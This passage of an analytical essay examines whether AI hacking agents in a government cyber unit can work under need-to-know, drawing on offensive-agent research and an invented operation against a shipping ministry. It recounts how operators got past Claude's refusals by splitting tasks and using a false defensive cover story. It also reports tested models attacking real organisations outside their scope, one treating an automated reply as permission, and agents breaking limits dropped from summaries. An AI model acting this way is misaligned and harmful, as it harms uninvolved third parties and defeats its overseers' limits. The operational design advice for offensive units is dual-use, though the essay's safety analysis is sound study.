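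GPT-4 is also an old model, and a current one such as Mythos presumably needs the description much less, so the measured gap is probably out of date. The experiment is still relevant to compartments because a few sentences of text made most of the difference between failure and success. Passing them on would have taken almost no time or effort, but it would also have disclosed the flaw, which a unit may want to keep secret.

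### Teams with a planner

Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024), in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, then divided the work among a team of agents and tested it on 14 flaws in web software that had become public only after GPT-4's training data ended. Nobody told the agents what the flaws were. A planning agent explored each website, and a manager then chose among six agents, most of them specialists in one type of attack.

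Without descriptions of the flaws, the team exploited 42 percent of them in five tries and 18 percent in one. A lone GPT-4 agent, also working without descriptions, exploited about half as many in five tries and about a quarter as many in one. A lone agent with the descriptions beat the team, so knowing the flaw helped more than dividing the work.

The researchers then removed parts of the team. When they replaced the specialists with one general-purpose agent, the success rate in a single try fell by about half. When they kept the specialists but sent them out at random, without the planner and manager, it fell 13-fold, and the rate in five tries fell 6-fold. The test covered only 14 flaws, and the 6-fold drop was from about six flaws to one, so the exact multiples mean little. But removing the planner and manager reduced success so much more than replacing the specialists that coordination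 seems to have contributed more than specialisation.

In one recorded run, the manager sent a specialist to the same site three times, focusing on the administration page after the first attempt. A second specialist then failed three times. The manager used those failures to work out where a third specialist should look, and the third specialist succeeded. It needed only the manager's conclusion, but the manager needed the results of the earlier attempts to reach that conclusion.

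In Incalmo, a language model plans the attack in terms of five broad tasks, such as scanning a network or looking for information on a machine, and specialised programs carry them out. The system keeps a record of the network and a list of possible routes through it, which both the planner and the programs can consult. On 40 test networks of 22 to 50 machines, Incalmo reached at least one important machine or file in 37. The best earlier system, in which one model did everything by typing commands, succeeded in 3.

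For ten of the networks, Singer and colleagues also tested a version in which the planner could not consult the shared record or the list of routes, though the programs still could. This version succeeded in one to five fewer networks, depending on the model used as planner. This is the closest that published work comes to testing need-to-know for a planner. The loss is considerable, and a strict compartment would probably cause a larger one. The planner presumably still received the results of each task, so it mostly lost a well-organised copy of the information rather than the information itself.

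Another result from the same study suggests that full information is not enough if a planner has to work at the wrong level of detail. When the researchers replaced the planner's five broad tasks with 19 detailed ones, it failed in all ten networks with all ten models they tried, even though it could consult the full record.

### When agents forget

Agents have also lacked information because they lost it. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and in a long operation early findings can drop out of its context or get buried in it. The effect is similar to withholding, because the agent doesn't have a fact when it needs it, even though the operation does.

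*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and classified 47 offensive systems by how independently they work. It names planning errors and context loss as the main failure modes of offensive agents, but does not count how often either occurs. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) attributes 74 of the failures in 195 trials with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard to lost context, more than to any other cause. *VulnBot* (2025) also found lost context to be the leading cause of failure in 220 experiments with open models.

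These were early models with small contexts. Deng and colleagues examined 200 failed runs by five systems, using a mix of older and newer models, and attributed 18 percent to forgetting. In a typical case, the agent found a password while exploring but no longer had it when it needed to use it. In another 12 percent, the agent completed individual stages but could not combine them into an attack, partly because it lost information between stages. The studies used different tasks and categories, so the lower figure does not prove that forgetting has become rarer, though a decline would not be surprising now that some models can take in a million tokens (roughly, pieces of words) at once.

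*Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) compares an old and a new version of PentestGPT, a well-known penetration-testing agent, on the same three targets. Extra memory did not improve either version, and the failure it was meant to fix never occurred in the new version's trials. Poor planning seems to have limited them instead. Three targets is a small sample, but the finding fits the work of Deng and colleagues, who got large improvements by having their agent estimate how hard each path would be.

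Better models remove forgetting as a cause of failure, but an agent can still fail because information was withheld from it. A larger context prevents an agent from losing a password it has seen, but does not help an agent that never received the password. An agent that has forgotten something can also look for it again, whereas one working under need-to-know may not have access to the place where it would look.

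The length of the task also matters. In the runs that Deng and colleagues studied, most failures on tasks of one to three steps came from missing tools or badly written commands, which better tools could fix. On a test network where an attack took five to ten steps across several machines, 79 percent of failures came from problems with planning and keeping track of what the agent had found. Similarly, the agents in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) did well on single, clearly defined flaws, but most failed at full attacks that required retaining context from one phase to the next. A short, self-contained job therefore loses much less when a unit separates it from the rest of the operation.

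### Single models that do everything

According to Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could each complete a simulated 32-step attack on a network without human help. The institute stressed that the test networks were small and weakly defended.

These results weaken the case that attacks need a team, but they do not show that an agent can succeed with only part of the picture. Each model carried out the whole attack, so whatever it found at step 5 was available to it at step 25, within the limits of its context and notes. Nobody withheld one machine's password from the agent attacking the next, as could happen in a compartmented team.

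The results also made some recent pessimism outdated. Dotterrer and colleagues wrote that agents could perform individual tasks but struggled to combine them, and cited a score of zero for GPT-5.2 Codex on a benchmark of multi-stage operations. That model is older than the two the institute tested. They also observed that agents often exploit a flaw once somebody directs them to it but have trouble recognising what deserves attention, which may remain true for longer.

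Deng and colleagues compare teams with single agents more directly. On 104 web security tasks with the older model GPT-4o, a single-agent system solved 28 percent and the best multi-agent system solved 39 percent. With GPT-5, the figures were 40 and 49 percent. Deng and colleagues conclude that system design matters less as models improve, and say that the gaps shrink by more than half. That is true in relative terms, but in percentage points the range across all five systems tested only narrowed from 12 to 9, and teams still did somewhat better. The systems also differed in their tools and reference material, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing the work.

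*From Capabilities to Performance* (2025) found that success depended less on the type of design than on whether the system kept its work coherent and coordinated. Looping, lost context and misuse of tools occurred in every type.

If this trend continues, units will have less reason to divide operations among agents. In 2024 a unit had a good reason to do so even if it did not care about secrecy, because the division made success more likely. A unit whose best model can do the whole job alone has to accept some loss of performance, or at least extra work, to divide the job for secrecy. It will also be tempted to give the job to one agent and put off setting up compartments.

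Suppose a unit gives each of the 32 steps to a different agent, and each handover has a 2 percent chance (an invented figure) of losing something a later step needs. The chance that all 31 handovers succeed is 0.98³¹, or about 53 percent. If five agents share the work, with four handovers, the chance is about 92 percent. These estimates are too pessimistic because real agents can sometimes recover what they have lost, but the calculation still suggests that a unit should divide the work among a few agents rather than many. The earlier calculation about leaks favored smaller compartments, because each agent then had less to leak.

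### Three kinds of withholding

Whether a unit can withhold information without hurting an agent's performance depends largely on how the agent would have used it. Some information is irrelevant to the task, some fits into a short summary, and some proves relevant only later.

Withholding irrelevant data from an agent does no harm and may help it. In one run that Singer and colleagues examined, an older system issued 108 commands and accumulated about 54,000 tokens of text. One command alone returned over 30,000 characters of file names. The researchers think such clutter makes it harder for a model to keep to a plan. Zhu and colleagues stripped images and styling from web pages before their agents read them, mainly to save money, and no agent needed what was removed. Withholding irrelevant data therefore serves both need-to-know and good engineering, but somebody must first know that the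 data is irrelevant.

**Facts that fit into a short summary** are easy to supply if someone knows who needs them. Examples are the flaw descriptions in the GPT-4 experiment and the manager's advice to the third specialist about where to look. A summary can also hide its source, so an agent can learn that a server runs a certain version of a program without learning who found this out or how. But a summary can reveal what the compartment was meant to protect, as a description of a secret flaw would.

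**Facts whose relevance appears only later** cause the most trouble, because whoever writes a summary doesn't yet know to include them. Singer and colleagues observe that a crucial clue may turn up on one machine but become meaningful only after several commands on another. The Equifax passwords are an example. If the agent on the first machine reports only what looks important at the time, the clue is lost.

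Incalmo summarises less. Its programs put their findings in a shared record, which the planner searches when a question comes up. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), which covers 36 general-purpose systems, notes that compressing context and retrieving knowledge conflict, and that systems tend to do worse if they use one mechanism for both. A compartmented unit faces the same conflict. A short summary protects secrets but discards details that may matter later, while a searchable record keeps those details but exposes everything in it to anyone whose searches aren't restricted.

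A unit could try to limit what each agent sees without withholding what it needs by letting it search the record only for particular things, with someone approving each request. This works when the agent knows what to ask for, but an agent is unlikely to ask about passwords on a web server if it doesn't know that anyone has been inside the server.

Psychologists study a related problem in human groups, called a hidden profile. They divide facts among the members so that the facts everyone shares point to a poor choice, and the group can see the better one only by pooling the rest. Groups often miss it, largely because they spend their time discussing what all of them already know. Members are free to share what they know, but they have no sign that their own piece of information matters to someone else.

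A team of agents could easily fail in the same way, and *From Capabilities to Performance* cites wider research in which teams of agents broke down because they misunderstood one another or coordinated badly. The version of Incalmo with the restricted planner tests this only partly, because it worsened one member's access to information but did not divide the facts among several members who then had to find out who knew what. A direct test would give the same attack to three teams: one whose members share everything, one whose members hold separate facts but may talk freely, and one whose members hold separate facts and may pass on only short summaries. The difference between the last two teams' results would show how much the compartments reduce performance.

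### The shipping ministry again

In the invented operation against the shipping ministry, an agent does not need most of the material it lacks. The table gives examples for each of the five agents.

| Agent | Can do without | Needs as a short summary | May need later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies the network and staff | The exploit's code | Which software the exploit works on | News that a department is moving to other servers |
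| Maintains the exploit | The ministry's name, the letters | The version and settings of the mail server | A plan to replace equipment |
| Looks after relays and credentials | The letters, the reason for the operation | Which accounts the unit uses | An order to staff to change their passwords |
| Translates the messages | The exploit, the relays | The officials' names and what the readers want to learn | Which technical changes threaten the unit's access |
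| Watches for other operations | The letters, the exploit's code | When and where the unit plans to act | Signs that the ministry has noticed an intruder |

The second column contains most of the operation's information, including thousands of private letters that four of the five agents don't need. Keeping the letters in one compartment barely hinders the unit. The third column is short, and the human planner can write most of it on one page before the operation begins.

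The last column is where the compartments may do damage, and most of its entries would first appear in the letters. The translator therefore has the same difficulty as the linguist earlier, and the clues may also be spread over several compartments. For example, a technician might mention new equipment in a letter in March. In the same week, the credentials agent might notice that a password has stopped working, and the agent studying the staff might find that the ministry has hired a contractor. None of these is alarming on its own, but together they suggest that the ministry is replacing its mail server and that the unit will soon lose its access. If each agent reports only what seems important within its own compartment, the planner may not hear about any of them.

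The planner can reduce the danger by giving the translator a list of subjects to report, such as equipment, passwords, contractors and moves. Some facts that would otherwise reach the planner late then appear in ordinary summaries, and the list can be general enough to reveal nothing about the exploit. However, it covers only what the planner has foreseen. A longer list catches more but also produces many useless reports. A vague instruction to report anything unusual would again leave the translator to judge what matters, without the context to do so.

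A full log of everything the agents find would be safer for the operation, because the planner could go back to the technician's letter after the password failed and see what it meant. But such a log carries the risks described earlier, and someone needs time to search it. A human planner reading reports from five agents that work day and night will soon fall behind, and may well hand the reading to another agent, which would then have the whole picture.

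### Narrow workers do not make a narrow planner

A defender of compartments can reply that specialised workers already succeed with narrow briefs. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, each specialist handled mostly one type of attack, and Incalmo's programs each do one kind of task. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that real attackers are already spreading the steps of their attacks across different models and systems. The unit need not tell a worker the whole plan if the worker can do its part without it.

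This is probably right for many workers. It is most plausible for short tasks with a clear result, such as translating a letter or checking whether an exploit works on a given version of a program. But the experiments support it less than they seem to, because giving workers narrow tasks did not always limit what they could see. Incalmo's programs could consult the shared record of the network, and they kept this access even when the researchers took it away from the planner. The specialists in the 2024 team had different instructions and reference documents, but all could access the same website. These designs come closer to dividing roles than to enforcing need-to-know.

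Most of Incalmo's successful workers were ordinary programs rather than agents. When Singer and colleagues replaced all five programs with language-model agents, the system failed in all three test networks. When they replaced one program at a time, the system could still succeed in all three, depending on which program they replaced. An ordinary program does its narrow job reliably because somebody specified in advance what it needs, so it has little need for the wider picture. But it cannot adapt to surprises, and that ability is a large part of the reason for using an agent. The models in that test are old, and newer ones might do better.

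In each of these systems, the planning side has the widest view, which allows the workers to have short briefs. None of this evidence suggests that the planner could work with a narrow view too. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which one model plans and maintains the context, a separate component carries out the commands, and another checks the results. The system's memory contains the plan's history, the actions taken and their outcomes. To write a good brief for a worker, the planner has to know what the other workers found and include only the findings that matter.

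A unit could also divide the planning, with one planner for getting into the network and another for the work inside it, each with its own workers. This should do little harm if the two planners need only a single, well-defined handover, for example of working access to the mail server and a page of notes. It will do more harm if the unit has to keep returning to the problem of entry, as it would after the ministry replaced its server. The planners then need each other's findings, and either they share so much that the division means little, or someone above them reads both sets of reports.

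## What an agent must know to stay within its orders

Keeping secrets from an agent can undermine premise 3, that the agent can still tell which targets and actions its orders cover. Some facts that would let it do harm would also let it refuse or stop. For example, an agent that knows who owns a machine could warn the owner, but it could also notice that it has broken into the wrong machine.

A unit can withhold from an agent the purpose of an operation, facts about the target, or the limits of the authorisation. In the shipping ministry example, the purpose is the government's reason for reading the mail. The facts about the target include who runs the mail server and who else uses it. The limits set what the unit may do on the server, for example that it may copy messages but not delete them. An agent that does not know the purpose cannot judge whether the operation is legitimate. If it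 does not know the facts, it may not notice that it has entered a hospital's server by mistake. If it does not know the limits, it may take forbidden actions even on the correct server.

### Hiding the purpose

In September 2025, Anthropic detected the espionage campaign mentioned earlier, which used its Claude model. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to attack and the final choice of data to take.

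Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, and the operators got around this in two ways. Their software hid the purpose of each attack by splitting it into small technical tasks, such as checking whether a password worked, that each looked legitimate by itself. The operators also falsely told Claude that they worked for security companies and that it was helping with defensive tests.

It is unclear how much splitting the tasks contributed. Anthropic writes that Claude carried out parts of the attacks without access to the wider malicious context. But Claude also tracked operations over several days and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value, which would be unusual in a defensive test. The cover story may therefore have mattered more than splitting the tasks.

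Outsiders cannot settle this because Anthropic published so little evidence. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the company released no technical traces that others could check. Jen Easterly, a former CISA director, credited Anthropic with disclosing the campaign but noted that nobody outside knew how the chains of agents worked or how often people had to step in. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, replied that the company had shared the technical traces privately with firms and research labs. That may help defenders, but it does not help anyone find out what each instance of Claude knew when it agreed to a task.

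A lawful service that divides its operations in the same way also loses the chance that an agent will see the purpose of a task and refuse it. An agent that only checks passwords cannot tell whether a minister or a criminal ordered the task. This matters if an officer uses the unit's agents to read a former partner's mail, or if an intruder takes over the planner's account.

How much the unit loses depends on how good the safeguard was. GTG-1002 got past Claude's refusals with a cover story, and a unit that conducts attacks will want a model that does not generally refuse them. It would probably keep only narrower refusals, such as for operations against its own country's citizens. According to Anthropic's account, the sustained nature of the GTG-1002 attack triggered detection, so the pattern across many requests revealed what single tasks had hidden. A service that runs a model on its own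 closed network has no outside company watching for such patterns and would have to appoint someone to do it.

The best reason for hiding the purpose from an agent is that it cannot reveal what it does not know. If a human source prompted the government's interest in the ministry, that source is safer when none of the agents knows the source exists. For most agents, this benefit seems to outweigh the drawback of not knowing the purpose. A translation agent seldom has to judge whether an operation is lawful, and people who work in compartments also rely on someone above them to have checked.

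The unit should still avoid cover stories. An agent that knows it is not cleared to know the purpose can ask when something looks odd, whereas a false purpose may lead it to dismiss the oddity. The unit can also disclose the legal authority without the reason, for example by saying that the operation covers a foreign government body and excludes private citizens. But GTG-1002's operators could have made the same claim, so a person or system other than the agent, perhaps the harness, would have to check that the authorisation was genuine before the task began.

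### False facts about the target

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what happened when the company's models had false information about where they were working. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. The models' task was to find a piece of secret information on another machine in a fictional network. The prompt told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests. The prompt also set no limits on where they could look.

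Three models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional company's name, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it carried on. In two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.
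- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. It had noted early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the machine belonged to a cloud account with no connection to the exercise.

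The research model stopped because of what it learned about who owned the machine. A unit that hides the owner from its agent, to protect the target's name, may remove the clue that would make the agent stop. Suppose the ministry gives up an internet address and a clinic takes it over. An agent that knows only the address will keep copying messages. If it had been told to expect letters about shipping, it would notice that it was reading about patients.

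The incidents also suggest that telling an agent something false can be worse than telling it nothing. The models were told they had no internet access, which gave them a reason to dismiss signs of a real network. If the prompt had not mentioned the internet, they might have taken those signs more seriously.

Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet at all if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. This is plausible, but it is a judgement rather than an experimental result, and Anthropic has an interest in finding fault with the prompt rather than the model. Anthropic also warns against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated incidents. It has since found a fourth, in tests by the same partner, and reports that a much larger scan found no others as severe. In all four, Anthropic had told Claude that there was no internet access.

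### Losing the limits

*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested what an agent does when it remembers its task but not the limits on it. This can happen by accident in long tasks, when the harness replaces a record that has grown too long with a summary. The summary can leave out a prohibition and still make sense.

Researchers at Tencent's Zhuque Lab gave five models simulated office and technical tasks, such as sorting mail, paying refunds and restoring failed software. An agent could always finish the task or stop without breaking its limits. The researchers counted a violation only if a forbidden action changed something in the simulation.

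In one task, the agent had to plan how to return a failed program to an earlier version, but not carry out the plan. If a preliminary check failed, it was to wait for the person in charge. When the check failed, an agent whose summary included these instructions asked that person what to do. Given a summary with only the goal, the failed check and the available fix, the same model changed the live system on its own.

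Summarising the record led to violations only when the summary dropped the limits. Across four tasks, the agents committed violations in 0 percent of runs with the full record, 0 percent with a summary that kept the limits, and 87 percent with a summary that dropped them. Each figure is based on 100 runs.

Both rates in this comparison are somewhat extreme. The researchers chose four tasks that had already produced many violations. Over the full set of ten, the rate was 62 percent, ranging from 30 to 92 percent by model. On the other six tasks, agents that could see their limits still broke them in 9 percent of the runs in which a forbidden action was available. Besides omitting the limits, some summaries also suggested a forbidden action. One described suspicious accounts as "ready for enforcement" when the agent was not allowed to suspend them. More neutral summaries might have led to fewer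 violations.

In a compartmented unit, limits could easily disappear from the planner's briefs, because the planner condenses what it knows for each worker, much as the harness condenses a long record. The planner may also leave out a limit on purpose because the limit is secret. For example, an order to stay away from a particular server reveals that the server is special, and perhaps that an ally is already inside it.

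Least privilege offers some protection when a limit gets lost. In the Tencent study, agents committed no violations when they had no means of taking a forbidden action. That result follows from the definition of a violation, but a unit should still remove dangerous tools where possible. Often the task needs those tools, so the unit can't remove them.

### Knowing the limits and crossing them

Clear limits do not guarantee that an agent will respect them. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the UK AI Security Institute tested it in a simulation, with the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they rely on) against targets outside the scope of the test, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).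 The rate was 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

AISI then rewrote the instructions so that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, but Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets. This result matters more to a cyber unit than the 29.2 percent figure, which appears to come from less explicit instructions. "Occasionally" is too vague to show how much the rewriting helped, but an explicit limit was not always enough.

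Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. It also defended its actions as harmless or not forbidden, as Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports.

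The main weakness of these tests is that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation. It could have taken more liberties because it thought nobody would get hurt, or behaved better because it suspected a test. AISI thinks the model might attempt the same things outside a simulation.

AISI has also seen agents leave their scope on the live internet. On 28 July 2026 it ran one cyber challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two in a single run with GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 apparently accounted for the other nine runs, about a fifth of the 43 in which it took part. Some of the agents that joined the Hugging Face attack also knew the attack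 was out of scope.

In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, Astra was less prone overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security rules. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company's figures, in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. Both organisations may be right, since a model can stay within its scope in one situation and exceed it in another. OpenAI cautions in a revision of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A unit would have to test a model on the kinds of orders it intends to give.

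### A minimum brief

A good brief therefore can't replace technical controls, but the Tencent results suggest that an agent is much more dangerous without one. Ying and colleagues recommend that a harness permanently keep the scope of the authorisation, the prohibited actions, the stopping conditions and the confirmation requirements, however much it shortens the rest of the record. A minimum brief for a cyber agent can contain much the same items. The table gives an example for an agent that enters the ministry's network.

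| Part of the brief | Example | What a leak would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets | The ministry's mail server and its backup, and no other machine | The target |
| Forbidden effects | Do not delete, change or delay any mail, or put a machine out of service | Little, except that the unit wants to stay unnoticed |
| Stopping conditions | Stop if the machine seems to belong to someone else, or if another intruder is present | Perhaps that other operations exist |
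| Whom to ask | The human planner; if no answer comes, do nothing further | How the unit makes decisions |

The brief does not include the purpose, the exploit's code or the other operations. It can be narrower for agents that do not enter the network. The translator's brief names a folder of messages as the permitted target and forbids sending them anywhere except to the planner.

Forbidding effects is more reliable than forbidding methods, because a capable agent may find a method that nobody thought to forbid. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later AISI test in which the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, given only an objective, took over a well-defended simulated network in every completed run. A mistake in the network's configuration also allowed the model to reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines. A ban on particular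 techniques would not have covered this route, because the designers did not know it existed, but an order not to delete mail applies whatever technique the agent uses.

The rule about whom to ask needs the most care. Astra's behaviour suggests the brief should specify that only a named person can approve an exception and that an automated reply never counts. It would be safer still if the harness blocked the action until that person approved it. Getting approval is difficult for agents such as ECHOTRIBBLE's, which are supposed to have little contact with their operators. They have to stop when in doubt, so their unit must accept that some operations will end early.

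### A secret list of targets

The brief is hardest to write if the list of permitted targets is too secret for the agent to see. Suppose the ministry's network has 1,000 machines and the authorisation covers twelve of them. The list of those twelve would reveal what the government is looking for, so the unit sets up a scope service, a small program that holds the list. The agent submits a machine's address, and the service returns "in scope" or "not in scope".

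An agent that asks about all 1,000 machines gets the whole list. At ten questions a second, this takes less than two minutes.

If the service also accepts ranges, the agent needs far fewer questions. It can first ask whether any of machines 1 to 500 is in scope, then keep halving the range that could contain the first target. Ten questions are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The agent then repeats the search among the machines after that target. If it knows there are twelve targets, it can find them all with at most 12 × 10 = 120 questions.

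The unit should therefore refuse questions about ranges and limit the number of questions. With a limit of 20, an agent that chose machines at random would find an average of 0.24 targets (20 × 12/1,000). But an agent that has explored the network can make better guesses, and if half of them are right, it learns ten of the twelve targets. The limit must also apply to the whole operation, since fifty instances with 20 questions each could cover all 1,000 machines if they pooled their answers.

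A strict limit also hinders an agent that is only trying to follow its orders. If it comes across 60 machines and can ask about only 20, it has to ignore the other 40 or guess, and the service is meant to prevent guessing.

Adding random errors to the service's answers does not work well here, although it can protect individuals in published statistics. A false "in scope" answer could send the agent into a stranger's computer, so the service can safely make errors only by rejecting permitted targets. Every "in scope" answer therefore still identifies a permitted target.

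A rejection can be revealing too. If the service rejects the ministry's main mail server, the agent may suspect that an ally is already there. The service should give the same rejection whatever the reason, but then the agent cannot tell whether a machine is off limits permanently or only for this week, so it has to ask the planner.

The unit could instead have the harness block any action against a machine not on the list. This is safer because it does not depend on the agent's obedience, but it does not keep the list secret, since the agent learns the same thing from a blocked attempt as from a "not in scope" reply. The harness could disguise its refusals as technical faults, but an agent that mistook a refusal for a fault would probably look for another way in.

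The simplest solution is often to give each agent its own short list. An agent that will enter three machines will learn that they are targets anyway, so the unit can name those three and keep the other nine secret. A scope service is worth the trouble only if nobody can predict which machines the agent will encounter. The unit should then treat every answer as a partial disclosure of the list, log the questions, and have a person investigate when an agent asks about machines it has no apparent reason to enter.

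## How an agent can infer what it was not told

An agent can learn the scope service's list by asking it questions. An agent can also infer a secret without asking about it, from material that the unit has good reason to supply. If it can, premise 4 fails even if the agents never exchange a message.

### Inference and aggregation

Inference means deducing a withheld fact from what one may see, and aggregation means combining individually harmless items into something sensitive. Database designers faced both problems long before language models. Suppose a personnel database hides individual salaries but reports totals. A user may learn that a unit's twelve members together earn $960,000 and that the eleven who are not linguists earn $890,000. Both answers are permitted, but subtracting one from the other gives the linguist's salary, $70,000. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of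 privacy in agents that work with data, describes this danger as the classic reason for regulating the release of statistics.

Aggregation can occur without deduction. For example, the secret list of twelve target machines reveals far more than any one name on it.

In American secrecy law, the same idea is called the mosaic theory. It holds that pieces of information with little or no value individually can become valuable in combination. *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (Pozen, 2005) traced the theory's development. Its most familiar use, according to Just Security, is to justify classifying documents and withholding them from Freedom of Information Act requesters. Executive Order 13526 allows an agency to classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal a sensitive connection that the items do not reveal individually.

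Pozen considered the mosaic theory essentially valid but objected that agencies applied it in ways nobody could disprove, since almost any document might be the missing piece for some unknown adversary. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, also finds it uncontroversial as a statement about the world but notes that people usually offer it as an argument.

A unit that fully applied the mosaic theory would withhold everything, and its agents would fail for lack of information. But the unit can test a mosaic claim in a way that a judge cannot. It can give a hundred fresh instances only the permitted material and ask each to name the ministry. If none comes close, the unit has some reason to think that model cannot infer the answer from the material, though a better model might.

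### Knowledge in the weights

A language model is unusually good at this kind of deduction because it has so much background knowledge. In the invented operation, the agent that maintains the exploit has not been told the ministry's name, but it needs the mail server's version and settings, which may include a language, a time zone and an unusual add-on. A human developer might infer nothing from these details, but a model that has read about the public bodies of many countries, their suppliers and their published contracts may know that very few organisations fit. The unit cannot remove this knowledge with an access list for the task.

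Staab and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration that models could infer a writer's location, income and sex from ordinary text, as Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) recount in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*. An agent with a search engine can infer more. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) gives the example of someone who posts an acceptance email from a 2025 security conference with the personal details covered up, and writes that it is their first paper. Another post mentions good food near campus, and the platform displays the city. An agent can then use the conference's public list of papers, which includes authors and universities, to narrow down who the person is.

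The weights may also contain facts that the unit thought it had deleted, such as target names removed from records of past operations before a model was trained on them. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a model can recover a missing fact from only indirect evidence scattered across its training examples. In one task, the training text gave distances between an unnamed city and known ones, and the model could then identify the city as Paris. Across five tasks, models could state such hidden facts and use them in new tasks without first writing out any reasoning. Training sometimes worked even when putting the same examples in the model's context did not. GPT-4 did better than the older GPT-3.5.

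*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) later reported a related ability, that models can use facts from earlier training data to make inferences about examples they see afterwards. If Army Cyber Command's retraining changes an agent's weights, removing the names from each lesson may not be enough. The risk would be greatest if many lessons came from the same target, because each could add evidence about it.

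### Counting clues in bits

Information theory measures this narrowing in bits. A clue worth one bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Suppose the exploit agent could be working against any of 1,024 organisations, all equally likely. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, the agent lacks 10 bits. Three clues can supply them:

| Clue | Organisations that fit it | Worth | Organisations left |
|---|---|---|---|
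| Sector | 1 in 8 | 3 bits | 128 |
| Language of the staff | 1 in 16 | 4 bits | 8 |
| Mail software | 1 in 8 | 3 bits | 1 |

None of the clues comes close to identifying the ministry by itself. Even the language leaves 64 organisations.

The bits add up like this only if the clues are independent. Suppose the language is used mainly in one country, where half of the organisations in the sector bought the same mail software. The software clue then rules out only four of the eight organisations left after the first two clues. It adds 1 bit instead of the 3 it would give on its own, and the agent still has to choose among four organisations.

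An agent can also combine clues that reveal little separately. Suppose a letter mentions a staff meeting at nine in the morning, and a server record shows a video call starting at 06:00 universal time. Either one alone reveals almost nothing about where the organisation is, but an agent that realises both refer to the same meeting can work out that the local time zone is three hours ahead of universal time. A person who checks each item separately for sensitive content would approve both.

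A capable model is also unlikely to start with 1,024 equally likely organisations. If it can use what it knows about intelligence services' interests to rule out all but 64 before the unit gives it any information, it needs only 6 more bits to identify the target. It may not need all 6, because an agent that meant to warn the ministry could warn four organisations almost as easily as one.

### Leakage as mutual information

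Real clues are often uncertain, and a measure called mutual information extends the count to them. For a secret S and some material O, it is

I(S; O) = H(S) − H(S | O).

H(S) is the uncertainty, in bits, of someone who has not seen the material, and H(S | O) is the average uncertainty that remains after they have seen it. The leakage is the difference. In the example, H(S) is 10 bits. If every operation were like this one, the independent clues would leak all 10 bits, while the overlapping clues would leak 8 and leave 2 bits of uncertainty.

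The leakage measures how much an agent could learn about the secret when O is what the agent receives, and how much somebody could learn about it from the agent's reports, searches or questions when O is what the agent produces.

If the leakage is zero, even a perfect reasoner can learn nothing about the secret from the material. A randomly chosen password comes close, because no letter or server setting depends on it, so a better model is no more likely to deduce it. The target is at the other extreme, because almost everything in the operation depends on it. The exploit falls in between. The agent that studies the network can see which software the ministry uses but not the flaw, although a skilled model that knows where to look might find the flaw on its own.

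Because mutual information is an average, it can hide rare but serious leaks. If an agent's notes reveal nothing in 99 operations out of 100 and name the target in the other one, the average leakage is only 0.1 bits, even though one target was fully exposed. A unit should therefore look at the worst cases as well as the average.

### Leakage along a chain of agents

*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) applies this measure to a chain of agents, each of which has its own secret and passes only its output to the next. The paper measures how much the last output reveals about all the secrets.

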